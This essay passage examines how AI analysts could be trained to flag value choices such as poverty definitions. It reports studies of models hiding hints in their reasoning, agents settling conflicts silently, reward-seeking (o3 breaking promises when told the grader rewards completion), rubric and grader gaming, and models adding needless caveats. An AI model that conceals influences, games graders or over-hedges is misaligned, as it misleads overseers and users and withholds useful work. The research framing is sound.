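Small changes in wording matter in AI answers too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. So caveats can change what readers conclude, at least when a question has a correct answer. Expressing doubt is less suitable for value judgements, because relying less on an answer doesn't help a reader know which definition fits her values.

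Readers who haven't followed an analysis will find it harder to work out what a flag implies. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while doing the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. The study is small and tested whether people got valid answers, not how they chose definitions, but it shows that checking takes time. Someone who delegates a whole analysis to save time may not want to work out how a different poverty line would have changed it, so the flag should include the result under that line.

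Disclosure has often fallen short at the last step, adjusting. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

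Those people had to estimate how far the advice was off, whereas a reader with a complete flag only has to decide which definition she accepts. This is probably the main advantage of flagging a definition over declaring an interest or a set of values.

She may still give too much weight to whichever result she reads first, which psychologists call anchoring. The Transmitter describes a study that gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. Herdağdelen and colleagues' analysts were in a similar position, because in 77% of the decisions the AI agent stated its preference before they had taken a side.

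An AI analyst could reduce anchoring by presenting both definitions before it calculates anything and asking the user which one fits her purpose. Researchers could test this with the farming task. They could ask analysts weeks beforehand whether a cooperative should care more about its total harvest or its typical member, then randomly assign them an agent that argues for one weighting or an agent that argues for both. If flags work as intended, analysts with the second agent should more often choose the weighting that fits their earlier answers.

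## Training AI systems to report their value presuppositions

An agent that presents both ways of weighting the farms must first recognise that the weighting is a value choice. To flag such choices, an AI analyst needs three abilities:

1. recognising that a choice involves values
2. knowing which option it took
3. saying so where the reader will see it.

An AI system can describe its work accurately and still fail to report a value presupposition. Suppose it has learned from thousands of reports to compare incomes with a fixed poverty line. It may write that comparison into its code without considering an alternative. If someone asked what the code does, it would answer correctly, but it wouldn't report the line as a choice because it never treated it as one.

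Another analyst might know the debate over poverty lines well but flag the wrong method, reporting that it used 60% of the median when its code uses 60% of the mean. For the five households, the number of poor would then stay at two instead of rising. A third analyst might compare the fixed and relative lines in its private reasoning, choose the fixed one and write only "poverty fell".

A reader who sees "poverty fell" can't tell whether the analyst overlooked the relative poverty line or chose not to mention it. The developer needs to know which happened, because training a model to be more candid won't help it report something it never noticed.

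### Whether models disclose what shaped their answers

Most of the evidence comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether it mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on two early reasoning models. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

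Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and newer models differ widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Readers of a report usually don't see the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) therefore examines the reasoning and the final answer separately, in 10,506 cases where an open-weight model had followed a misleading hint.

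| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93.0% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer in only 19.6% of cases. The type of hint also mattered. Answers usually disclosed that the model had followed the professor, but rarely that it had followed its own supposed earlier answer.

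Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern". Such words can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, so the 55.4% probably includes some cases where the model never discussed the hint. The difference between models is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that training affects how much reaches the reader.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can leave out a hint without being false, because any short account of a model's computation omits a lot. They also found that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed to reason at greater length. This is a fair defence of the models, but a flag is supposed to state the value presuppositions that a short account leaves out.

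The problem persists in recent models from the leading companies. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that these models follow simple hints, often without disclosing it, though some do this far more than others. They follow complex hints much less often.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) questioned models after they answered to find out whether they had failed to notice hints in the questions or failed to report them. The 11 models tested mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and didn't report them. However, the follow-up question told the models what to look for, and they could look back at the original question. The 20.7% figure is also based partly on trials in which the model ignored the hint, so leaving it out did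 no harm.

All these figures are probably optimistic for value presuppositions, because a model can cite a hint in its prompt, while a definition inherited from training data isn't written there. The hint tests are more relevant to prompts like those of Miao and colleagues, where a short paragraph gave the agent a view on immigration. If models often omit a professor's opinion that changed their answer, we shouldn't expect them to report, unprompted, that such a paragraph affected their choice of measure.

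### Agents that settle conflicts silently

An analyst choosing between a fixed and a relative poverty line has two legitimate standards and no rule for ranking them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) studied agents in a similar position. In one scenario, the user deploys software to an old server, according to saved notes about her, but the company's written procedures require a new one. Neither source has priority. Pandey tested three open-weight models on 52 such conflicts, in 1,383 total runs. The agent disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89.0% of runs. It stopped to ask in 5.9%, and in 5.1% it went ahead but mentioned the conflict or justified its choice.

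Much of this failure to disclose came from the format. When agents acted by calling a tool, which means sending a command to another program, 98.8% of the runs contained no text, so they could not include a disclosure. But 70% of the replies with text didn't mention the conflict either. Pandey identified disclosures by their wording and would have missed some paraphrases, and the models were not the most capable available. Still, the format probably has a similar effect on AI analysts, which also make most of their choices by running code.

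In conflicts over facts and procedures, the agents also leaned towards whichever source appeared closer to the task in the prompt. If an agent had said it chose a source because company procedures are more reliable, that explanation would have been incomplete at best. An analyst can likewise disclose which definition it used but be wrong about why it used that definition.

Pandey then added a rule that the company's procedures always take precedence. One model had stopped to ask in 31 of the 79 replies that contained text before the rule was added, and it did so in 11 of 53 afterward. Asking less often makes sense if the rule settles the matter, but the user is then less likely to learn that the agent overrode her saved instruction. Developers who give AI analysts a standing definition of poverty may see the same side effect unless they also explicitly ask for flags.

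### Agents that know more than they tell

Customer-service agents can usually see rules and records that the customer can't. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The shop could only cancel whole orders. One agent told her this, and she decided not to cancel. Another agent, which had to write private notes before every step, didn't mention the rule. It asked her to confirm the reason for cancelling, and she did.

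Li and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and found that making them write private notes didn't reliably improve the service or lead to fuller replies. They also took failed conversations with two of the models, rewrote one of the agent's replies and let the conversation continue. Adding the information the customer had lacked corrected the agent's first change to an order or booking in 11.7% of cases. Adding material from the agent's own notes corrected it in 6.5%, barely more than the 6.1% from only making the reply wordier.

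So the notes often can't have contained what the customer needed. The agents had access to the shop's rules but apparently didn't recognise which ones mattered for her decision. In these cases, publishing the agent's private reasoning wouldn't have been enough. The same may be true of an AI analyst that knows about relative poverty but never connects it with the minister's question.

An older study, *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), found the opposite pattern when it gave reasoning models questions that lacked information needed to answer them. The models often flagged the possible gap early in their reasoning, but they kept working on the question and rarely declined to answer. The question "Did poverty fall?" also lacks necessary information unless someone specifies a poverty line.

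### Instructions and examples

Developers have at least six ways to get a model to flag its value choices, and they work on different abilities.

| Method | What the model has to go on | Ability it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A prompt, or a specification of how the model should behave | Saying |
| Labelled examples | Flags that experts have written for real analyses | Recognising |
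| Reinforcement learning | A grader's score for the flags in each report | Saying |
| Separate honesty report | A score for honesty that doesn't affect the score for the task | Saying |
| Log of forks | A check of the log against the code | Knowing |
| Second model as auditor | The auditor's objections | Recognising, if the auditor notices different things |

Giving instructions is the easiest method, and Li and colleagues found that it helped somewhat. They prompted agents to tell customers about relevant facts, options, limits and consequences before asking for a decision. Among agents that wrote private notes, this prompt raised the success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

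Mehta got a more dramatic result, but with a more serious drawback. Models told to look for hints and state whether they would follow them reported a hint in every trial of the main experiment, but also in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Mehta searched the replies for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply that there were *no* hints may have counted as a report, which would exaggerate both figures. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference.

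The other drawbacks don't depend on that wording. The instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and raised the rate at which models followed the misleading hints by 23.7 points. An instruction to look for value choices might therefore change which definition an AI analyst picks as well as what it discloses. Developers should compare the analyses with and without the instruction, not just count the flags.

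Developers can train a model to follow a specification across many tasks instead of repeating it in every prompt. A general rule such as "disclose your value judgements" relies on the model to recognise them. A narrower rule could require the model to quote the line of code that defines a word such as "poor", "healthy" or "need" whenever that word appears in a conclusion. The model can follow this rule without first deciding whether the definition is controversial, but the rule only covers words that somebody has listed.

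Labelled examples could teach a model to recognise value choices it would otherwise inherit. Experts would go through real analyses, mark the value choices and write a flag for each. The model might instead learn which topics usually get flags. If most of the examples concern poverty lines, it may flag every poverty line and miss the use of cost to measure need. Matched pairs should help, such as one study in which the choice of poverty line reverses the result and another in which it makes no difference. Experts also pass on their own blind spots, and they might well have left the use of cost to measure need unmarked before anyone objected to it.

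### Rewarding flags, and the grader problem

Reinforcement learning can train a model to flag value presuppositions without people having to write every flag by hand. The model writes a report, a grader (often another model) scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the model learns to produce the flags that score well, and these may not be the ones the reader needs.

Suppose a grader gives a model one point for stating its definition of poverty, one for naming an alternative and one for reporting the alternative's effect on the result. A model that uses a fixed poverty line of 10 could earn all three points by reporting that a line of 8 shows no change, or by reporting that poverty rose when measured against 60% of the median. The second flag is far more useful, but both would earn three points, so the model wouldn't learn to prefer it. If the grader gave points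 for every flag, the model would also learn to add more flags, whether or not they were useful.

A better grader could rerun the analysis and reward only flags that change the decision. It would still give full marks to a report that left out the relative line, unless the grader identified that line independently.

A model may also learn to aim at the grader's approval in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

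Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the reverse is true. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. They ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run.

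| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which models could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on.

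This was one training run, and the versions had no safety training, so a released model might behave better. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on models reasoning about how they will be graded, so the concern isn't limited to o3.

An AI analyst that flags its poverty line in every graded report might therefore stop when it believes that nobody is grading, or that the grader prefers a headline finding without caveats. To test this, developers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of the analyst that graders reward flags and researchers dislike them, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy flags its definitions much more often, the model is flagging them to please the grader.

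### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a "confession" when a further message asks for one after its answer. The confession must list the instructions that the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and name any uncertainties or "tough judgement calls". A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

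OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. For example, if it had broken its instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one in five violations.

The method worked surprisingly well even with a poor grader. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that admitting a fault is usually easier than defending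 a lie. The model can show what it did wrong, and the grader only has to check that one thing.

This reasoning applies to value choices that the model has recognised. "I set the poverty line at 10" is easy to write and to check against the code. But an analyst that overlooked the poverty line could list its rounding and its treatment of missing incomes, and get full marks from a grader that had overlooked it too. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as not realising that the answer contained a mistake. A model may similarly not realise that a definition inherited from its training data is a value choice.

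Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer developers' questions honestly and still leave out things they didn't know to ask about. They also tried using confessions to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is close to what a flag has to reveal. A monitor that read the confession often did worse at this than one that read the chain of thought.

The 4.4% figure also concerns broken instructions, and an AI analyst asked whether poverty fell doesn't break any by using a fixed poverty line. That choice belongs in the confession's list of judgement calls, but OpenAI hasn't reported how complete those lists are. Measuring their completeness would be the obvious next step for anyone who wants to use confessions to report value presuppositions.

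Models without such training report little about themselves. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that four models voluntarily reported only about 16% of their misbehaviour, and that incentives mostly increased reports of minor problems.

### A log of forks

Developers could also require an AI analyst to log each choice it makes as it writes the code, along with the alternatives and its reason. This gives the analyst a place to disclose its choices, which Pandey's silent tool calls lacked. A program can check much of the log. If the analyst logs a poverty line of 10 and writes that 60% of the median would reverse the result, the program can rerun the analysis with that line and compare the results. Developers can then reward logs that match the code during training. Checking for that match would catch the analyst that confused the median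 with the mean.

Some choices don't show in the code, however. If a dataset has one row per household, an analyst that counts the rows has counted households rather than people without writing anything that looks like a decision. The analyst should therefore also work backwards from the conclusion and record in the log what each number counts and what each evaluative word means.

The recorded reasons are harder to check than the choices. An analyst could write "standard in the literature" beside every option, and this might be true each time. Developers can test whether a reason is stable, for example by reordering the definitions in the prompt. If the analyst then picks a different definition and gives an equally confident reason for it, the recorded reason isn't what determined the choice.

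### Whether a second model shares the first one's blind spots

The remaining method is to have another model look for value choices that the analyst missed. Gao and Xiao already use different agents to list forks and to check them. This helps less if the second model misses the same choices as the analyst.

Suppose an AI analyst misses 30 of the 100 value choices in an analysis. A second model that audits the analysis and also misses 30%, but independently, would catch 21 of those and leave 9. If 20 of the 30 are blind spots that the models share, the auditor can catch only about 7 of the other 10, which leaves 23, and if they share all 30, it catches none.

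The closest evidence suggests that many models share some blind spots. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models, including versions of Claude and Qwen, judge the reliability of sources. All four were influenced by whether a source described its methods in a scientific style, but they judged sources with impossible statistics to be about as reliable as those with valid ones. Letting the models reason first didn't correct this. The study didn't have models audit one another's analyses, but its results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning, or a model from another company, will find what the first model missed.

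A copy of the same model can still be a useful auditor because its job differs from the analyst's, and a direct question may bring out a choice that the analyst could identify but left out. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model writing a confession has access to its internal processing from writing the answer, which an outside model lacks. They don't yet know how much this access improves the confession. It could help the model report which definition its analysis used, but it probably wouldn't help the model notice a definition it always uses without considering alternatives.

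A model from another company is a better auditor, since Gao and Xiao found that two companies' models differed more in what to measure than in statistical methods. The auditor still shouldn't have to rely on its own judgment of what is controversial, so developers can give it the definitions in official use and objections from the people affected. A model that would never have raised the case of sick patients with low medical bills can still check whether the report addresses their objection.

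## Flags that are too many or too general

An AI analyst that has learned to report its value choices can still report them badly. It may write boilerplate flags that would fit almost any study, such as "definitions of poverty vary". It may also over-flag, attaching many specific flags to choices that don't matter. For the five households, it might flag that a fixed line of 9.5 also shows poverty falling from two households to one, then add a flag for a line of 10.5 and another for rounding. All three would be accurate, but a reader who gave up after them would miss the flag on the relative line.

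### A substitution test for boilerplate

We can test whether a flag is boilerplate by moving it to another report on the same subject and checking whether it is still true. "Other definitions of poverty may give different results" would be true in a report on any country in any year. "By a common measure, an income below 60% of the median, poverty rose from one household to two" would be false in nearly every other report. "A relative line could give a different result" is harder to judge because it includes an alternative, but it would fit every study that uses a fixed line, so it is boilerplate too.

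The tester should first replace any details that merely identify the study, or an analyst could pass by writing "definitions of poverty vary for these five households". Developers could automate the test by removing such details from a flag, giving a second model the flag and ten reports on poverty, and asking which report the flag came from. If the model is right only about one time in ten across many flags, the flags are boilerplate.

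A sentence that fails the test can still be worth including. Saying that anyone who counts the poor has to choose a poverty line may help readers understand the flag that follows, but it shouldn't count as a flag itself. The test also can't detect over-flagging, since the flag about a line of 9.5 passes because it fits this report and hardly any other.

### How training rewards surplus flags

Suppose training costs a model *m* for missing a choice that matters and *f* for flagging one that doesn't. If a choice matters with probability *p*, leaving it out costs *pm* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*f*. Flagging is therefore the cheaper option when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which is the same as

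*p* > *f*/(*m* + *f*).

If failing to flag a choice that matters is nine times as bad as flagging one that doesn't, the model should flag any choice with more than a 10% chance of mattering. As the penalty for an unnecessary flag falls to zero, so does this threshold. If a developer penalises missed choices but not unnecessary flags, the model's best policy is therefore to flag everything.

Suppose a study contains 40 value choices. Two of them have a 90% chance of mattering, eight have a 20% chance, and 30 have a 2% chance. On average, four of the 40 matter.

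| Cost of a miss and of a surplus flag | Threshold | Flags | Flags that matter, on average | Choices missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 9 and 1 | 10% | 10 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 9 and 0 | 0% | 40 | 4.0 | 0 |

An analyst who raises 40 flags instead of 10 catches another 0.6 relevant choices and adds 29.4 irrelevant flags. Recall (the share of relevant choices that the analyst flags) rises from 85% to 100%, while precision (the share of flags that are relevant) falls from 34% to 10%.

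The formula treats flags as independent, but readers have limited attention, so each extra flag probably does more harm than the one before. Instead of estimating *p*, the analyst can often run the decision test, which brings *p* close to 0 or 1. The threshold then matters mostly for choices the analyst can't test, for example because the data are missing.

Boilerplate arises slightly differently, from graders that reward a report for containing something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including things such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning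 for Language Models* (2026) gives a typical item from this research, which requires the response to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. A model can satisfy it by adding the same sentence to every answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without them preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 2.91 points less concise and 1.10 points less relevant. The researchers describe their evidence about the cause as correlational because they didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

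The same study also found that graders sometimes gave credit for touching on the right topic when the criterion required a precise claim. Such cases made up 21.1% of the credits that a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected. A grader checking whether a report gives a rival definition of poverty could make the same mistake by accepting "definitions vary".

### Caveats in current AI answers

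Some recent models add needless caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them so that they would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words. The revisions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1.30, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

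Two PhD students then checked 60 such qualifications, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. GPT-6 Astra was more useful when it withdrew a claim altogether, because the students judged most of those withdrawals justified.

The number of qualifications that models added depended heavily on the wording of the request. They added almost none when asked only to polish a paragraph, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when asked for text that would survive peer review. An instruction to "disclose all value judgements" might well have a similar effect, although the qualifications in this study were not flags on definitions.

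Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a caveat that the model was not a medical professional, or not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% to 0.97%. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, but the rate also fell in each later year.

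*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because 97% of 908 answers from four models advised seeing a professional. But Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count such advice as a disclaimer. Models may have stopped describing themselves while still advising people to see a professional.

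Most of the models usually gave that advice even when the symptoms were suitable for self-care. The *urgent* referrals were more informative, since only 4% to 10% of them, depending on the model, went to people with low-urgency complaints. A caveat that appears in nearly every answer can therefore still help if its strength varies with the risk. But in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a test with ten fictional cases, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful.

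Models also leave out caveats that readers need. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but *MRI-Eval* (2026) found no relationship between hedging and errors in 5,460 answers about MRI scanners.

Another result in *Wrong with Confidence* is more relevant to value presuppositions. Some of its questions left out what they referred to, so a model had to assume something to answer them. Only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context first. "Did poverty fall?" similarly leaves out the definition of poverty. An AI analyst could answer it with a page of caveats and still not tell the reader which definition it assumed.

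### What AI judges and human users reward

Developers could use AI judges or human users to decide how many caveats a report should have, but the two groups seem to judge reports differently. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where people submit their own data and question, receive two complete analyses by different AI models, and choose one before learning which model wrote it. They collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. They gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges, each of which agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time.

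| | Human users | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the report with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% on average |
| Chose the report with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% on average |
| Chose the more correct report when the other had better figures (37 pairs) | 40.5% | 67.6% to 78.4% |

In their written explanations, the AI judges favoured reports that stated limitations, confidence intervals and the conditions under which a conclusion holds. But Sun and colleagues suggest that users often want to find the key results quickly. They warn that a grader that heavily rewards explicit limitations can undervalue clear communication.

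This evidence is only suggestive. Sun and colleagues did not count the caveats in each report, so we don't know whether adding one would have won or lost votes. Users evidently didn't object to length, and most often said they chose the winning report because it was more complete. The last row of the table also favours the AI judges, because those judges had decided which report was more correct.

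Liao and colleagues tested the effect of caveats on AI judges more directly by removing only the unsupported qualifications from 144 rewritten paragraphs. Two AI reviewers then lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though some of the drop may be due to other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers compared GPT-6 Astra's cautious rewrites with its merely polished ones and found the cautious ones harder to read and their authors less certain. The readers understood both equally well, although the comprehension questions may have been too easy to show a difference.

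A developer who trains an AI analyst on AI judges' scores will probably get too many flags. Training on human votes could remove flags that people need, since users often preferred the report with better charts to the one the judges considered more correct. A flag is meant to help a reader reach the conclusion that fits her own idea of poverty, and neither the scores nor the votes measure whether she did.

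People accept some kinds of caution. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants explained how they would like scientists to report findings. They valued wording that tied a finding to a specific study, but strongly disliked claims that something "might" be so. This somewhat supports using specific flags rather than vague ones.

### What happens when warnings pile up

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of requiring companies and professionals to disclose information. They argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) that mandatory disclosure fails to improve people's decisions and often harms those it is meant to help. In a summary of their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than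 good".

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach by ignoring many situations where disclosure seems to work. The objection seems right about the word "cannot". A two-sentence flag beside a headline has little in common with a contract that everybody clicks through. But forty such flags would start to resemble that contract, even if each were reasonable alone.

California's Proposition 65 shows how boilerplate arises outside AI. The law requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A short version of the warning didn't have to identify a chemical. According to the National Law Review, the state regulator was concerned that many businesses used this version "prophylactically", to protect themselves from lawsuits without identifying any particular exposure. In terms of the formula, businesses had reason to over-warn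 because an unnecessary warning cost almost nothing compared with what a missing one could cost.

The regulator now requires short warnings to name at least one chemical. According to JD Supra's *Proposition 65*, the change took effect in January 2025, and businesses have three years to comply. The reform does more to make warnings specific than to prevent unnecessary ones, because a business can still name a chemical that poses little danger in its product.

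Medicine has the most data on people who see too many specific warnings. Hospital software alerts doctors when they order a drug that might endanger the patient, and doctors can override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

Many of these overrides were sensible. In one of the studies, doctors overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. But in another, they overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, and only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. All five studies that examined the consequences linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs. So we can't tell from a high override rate alone whether doctors are dismissing needless alerts or missing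 real dangers.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes alert fatigue as a gradual loss of responsiveness to one type of alert, and notes that it may spread to other types. If flags on value presuppositions work the same way, a run of trivial flags about rounding could make readers skip a more important one about the poverty line.

Fewer alerts can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, so only about four mattered. The hospital cut the number of alerts by 75% by using more selective criteria, and doctors accepted the new system better. Even if the remaining 12 alerts included all four important ones, two-thirds would still be insignificant. Better acceptance also doesn't show that the new criteria kept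 every important alert.

These comparisons are limited because a doctor must dismiss an alert before continuing, whereas someone reading a report can skim past a flag. Readers may therefore tolerate more flags than doctors tolerate alerts, but they can also ignore flags more easily.

### Remedies and what they may hide

Developers have several ways to reduce surplus flags, and each can also remove something a reader needs.

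| Remedy | Fault it mainly reduces | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of flags | Over-flagging | Relevant choices beyond the cap |
| Ranking by effect on the result | Over-flagging | Choices with effects that nobody can calculate |
| Layered report | Over-flagging | Anything below the first layer |
| Stating how the number would change | Boilerplate | Choices that the data can't test |
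| Penalty for surplus flags | Both | Real value choices that the grader doesn't recognise |

A cap on the number of flags is the simplest limit to enforce. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a soft cap on hedges when training a model to describe images. A caption of typical length can contain one to three hedges without penalty, and the penalty for further hedges grows quickly. A soft cap suits value choices better than a strict one, because some studies have five value choices that matter and others have none. An analyst might still raise as many flags as it can without penalty in a study that needs none, or pack four choices into one long flag.

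When a report can include only a limited number of flags, the size of each flag's effect is an imperfect guide to which ones to keep. Suppose a job scheme raises families' incomes by 10 a week, and a minister will keep it if the gain is at least 2. One alternative definition of income raises the gain to 25, and another lowers it to 1. The first has the larger effect, but only the second would change her decision. An AI analyst should therefore rank flags by whether they change the decision, and use the size of the effect to break ties. It also needs to rank combinations of choices, because two choices with small effects can together reverse a result.

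In a layered report, the headline comes with the one or two most important flags, a later section covers the rest, and a file lists everything. Sun and colleagues propose a similar layering over time, in which agents deliver an initial report quickly and then continue to run checks. They note that when users stopped an unfinished analysis after the competing one had arrived, they did so within ten minutes 80.6% of the time. The initial report should therefore include any alternatives that could reverse the headline. If an analyst calculates the relative poverty line only in the later checks, an impatient reader will leave believing that poverty fell.

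The best remedy for boilerplate is to require each flag to state how the number would change, because the analyst then has to recalculate it under the alternative assumption, and someone else can repeat the calculation. But an absolute rule would force an analyst without national income data to omit the flag on the relative poverty line or invent a figure. The analyst should instead be allowed to say which data are missing.

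#### Penalties and filters

A penalty for surplus flags addresses the cause directly by raising *f* above zero, but stating the penalties in a prompt may not be enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a similar rule for declining to answer questions, using versions of four small open models. At one threshold, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But raising the confidence that the prompt required for an answer from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point. Larger models have done somewhat better in other tests, though *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering difficult questions as the stated penalties for errors rose.

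An AI analyst might likewise fill a section headed "Value choices" regardless of its instructions about costs. A separate program could apply the threshold instead. Moon found that this gave better control, but a threshold calibrated on one set of questions could work badly on another. Developers would have to recalibrate it for different kinds of study.

Banning caveats outright also has dangers. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) asked a model to expand 25 business drafts into reports.

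| Method | Needless defensive claims | Unsupported facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 2 |
| Instruction to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 |

In the last method, one agent lists possible objections and another estimates how likely an ordinary reader is to raise each one. The writer sees only those above a threshold. Hiding the unlikely objections seems to matter, because when Chang gave the writer every objection with its probability and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, the writer still wrote about one with a probability of 10%. The test was small and relied on an AI assessor, but the result fits Moon's finding that a threshold works better when it is applied outside the model than when the model is told to follow it.

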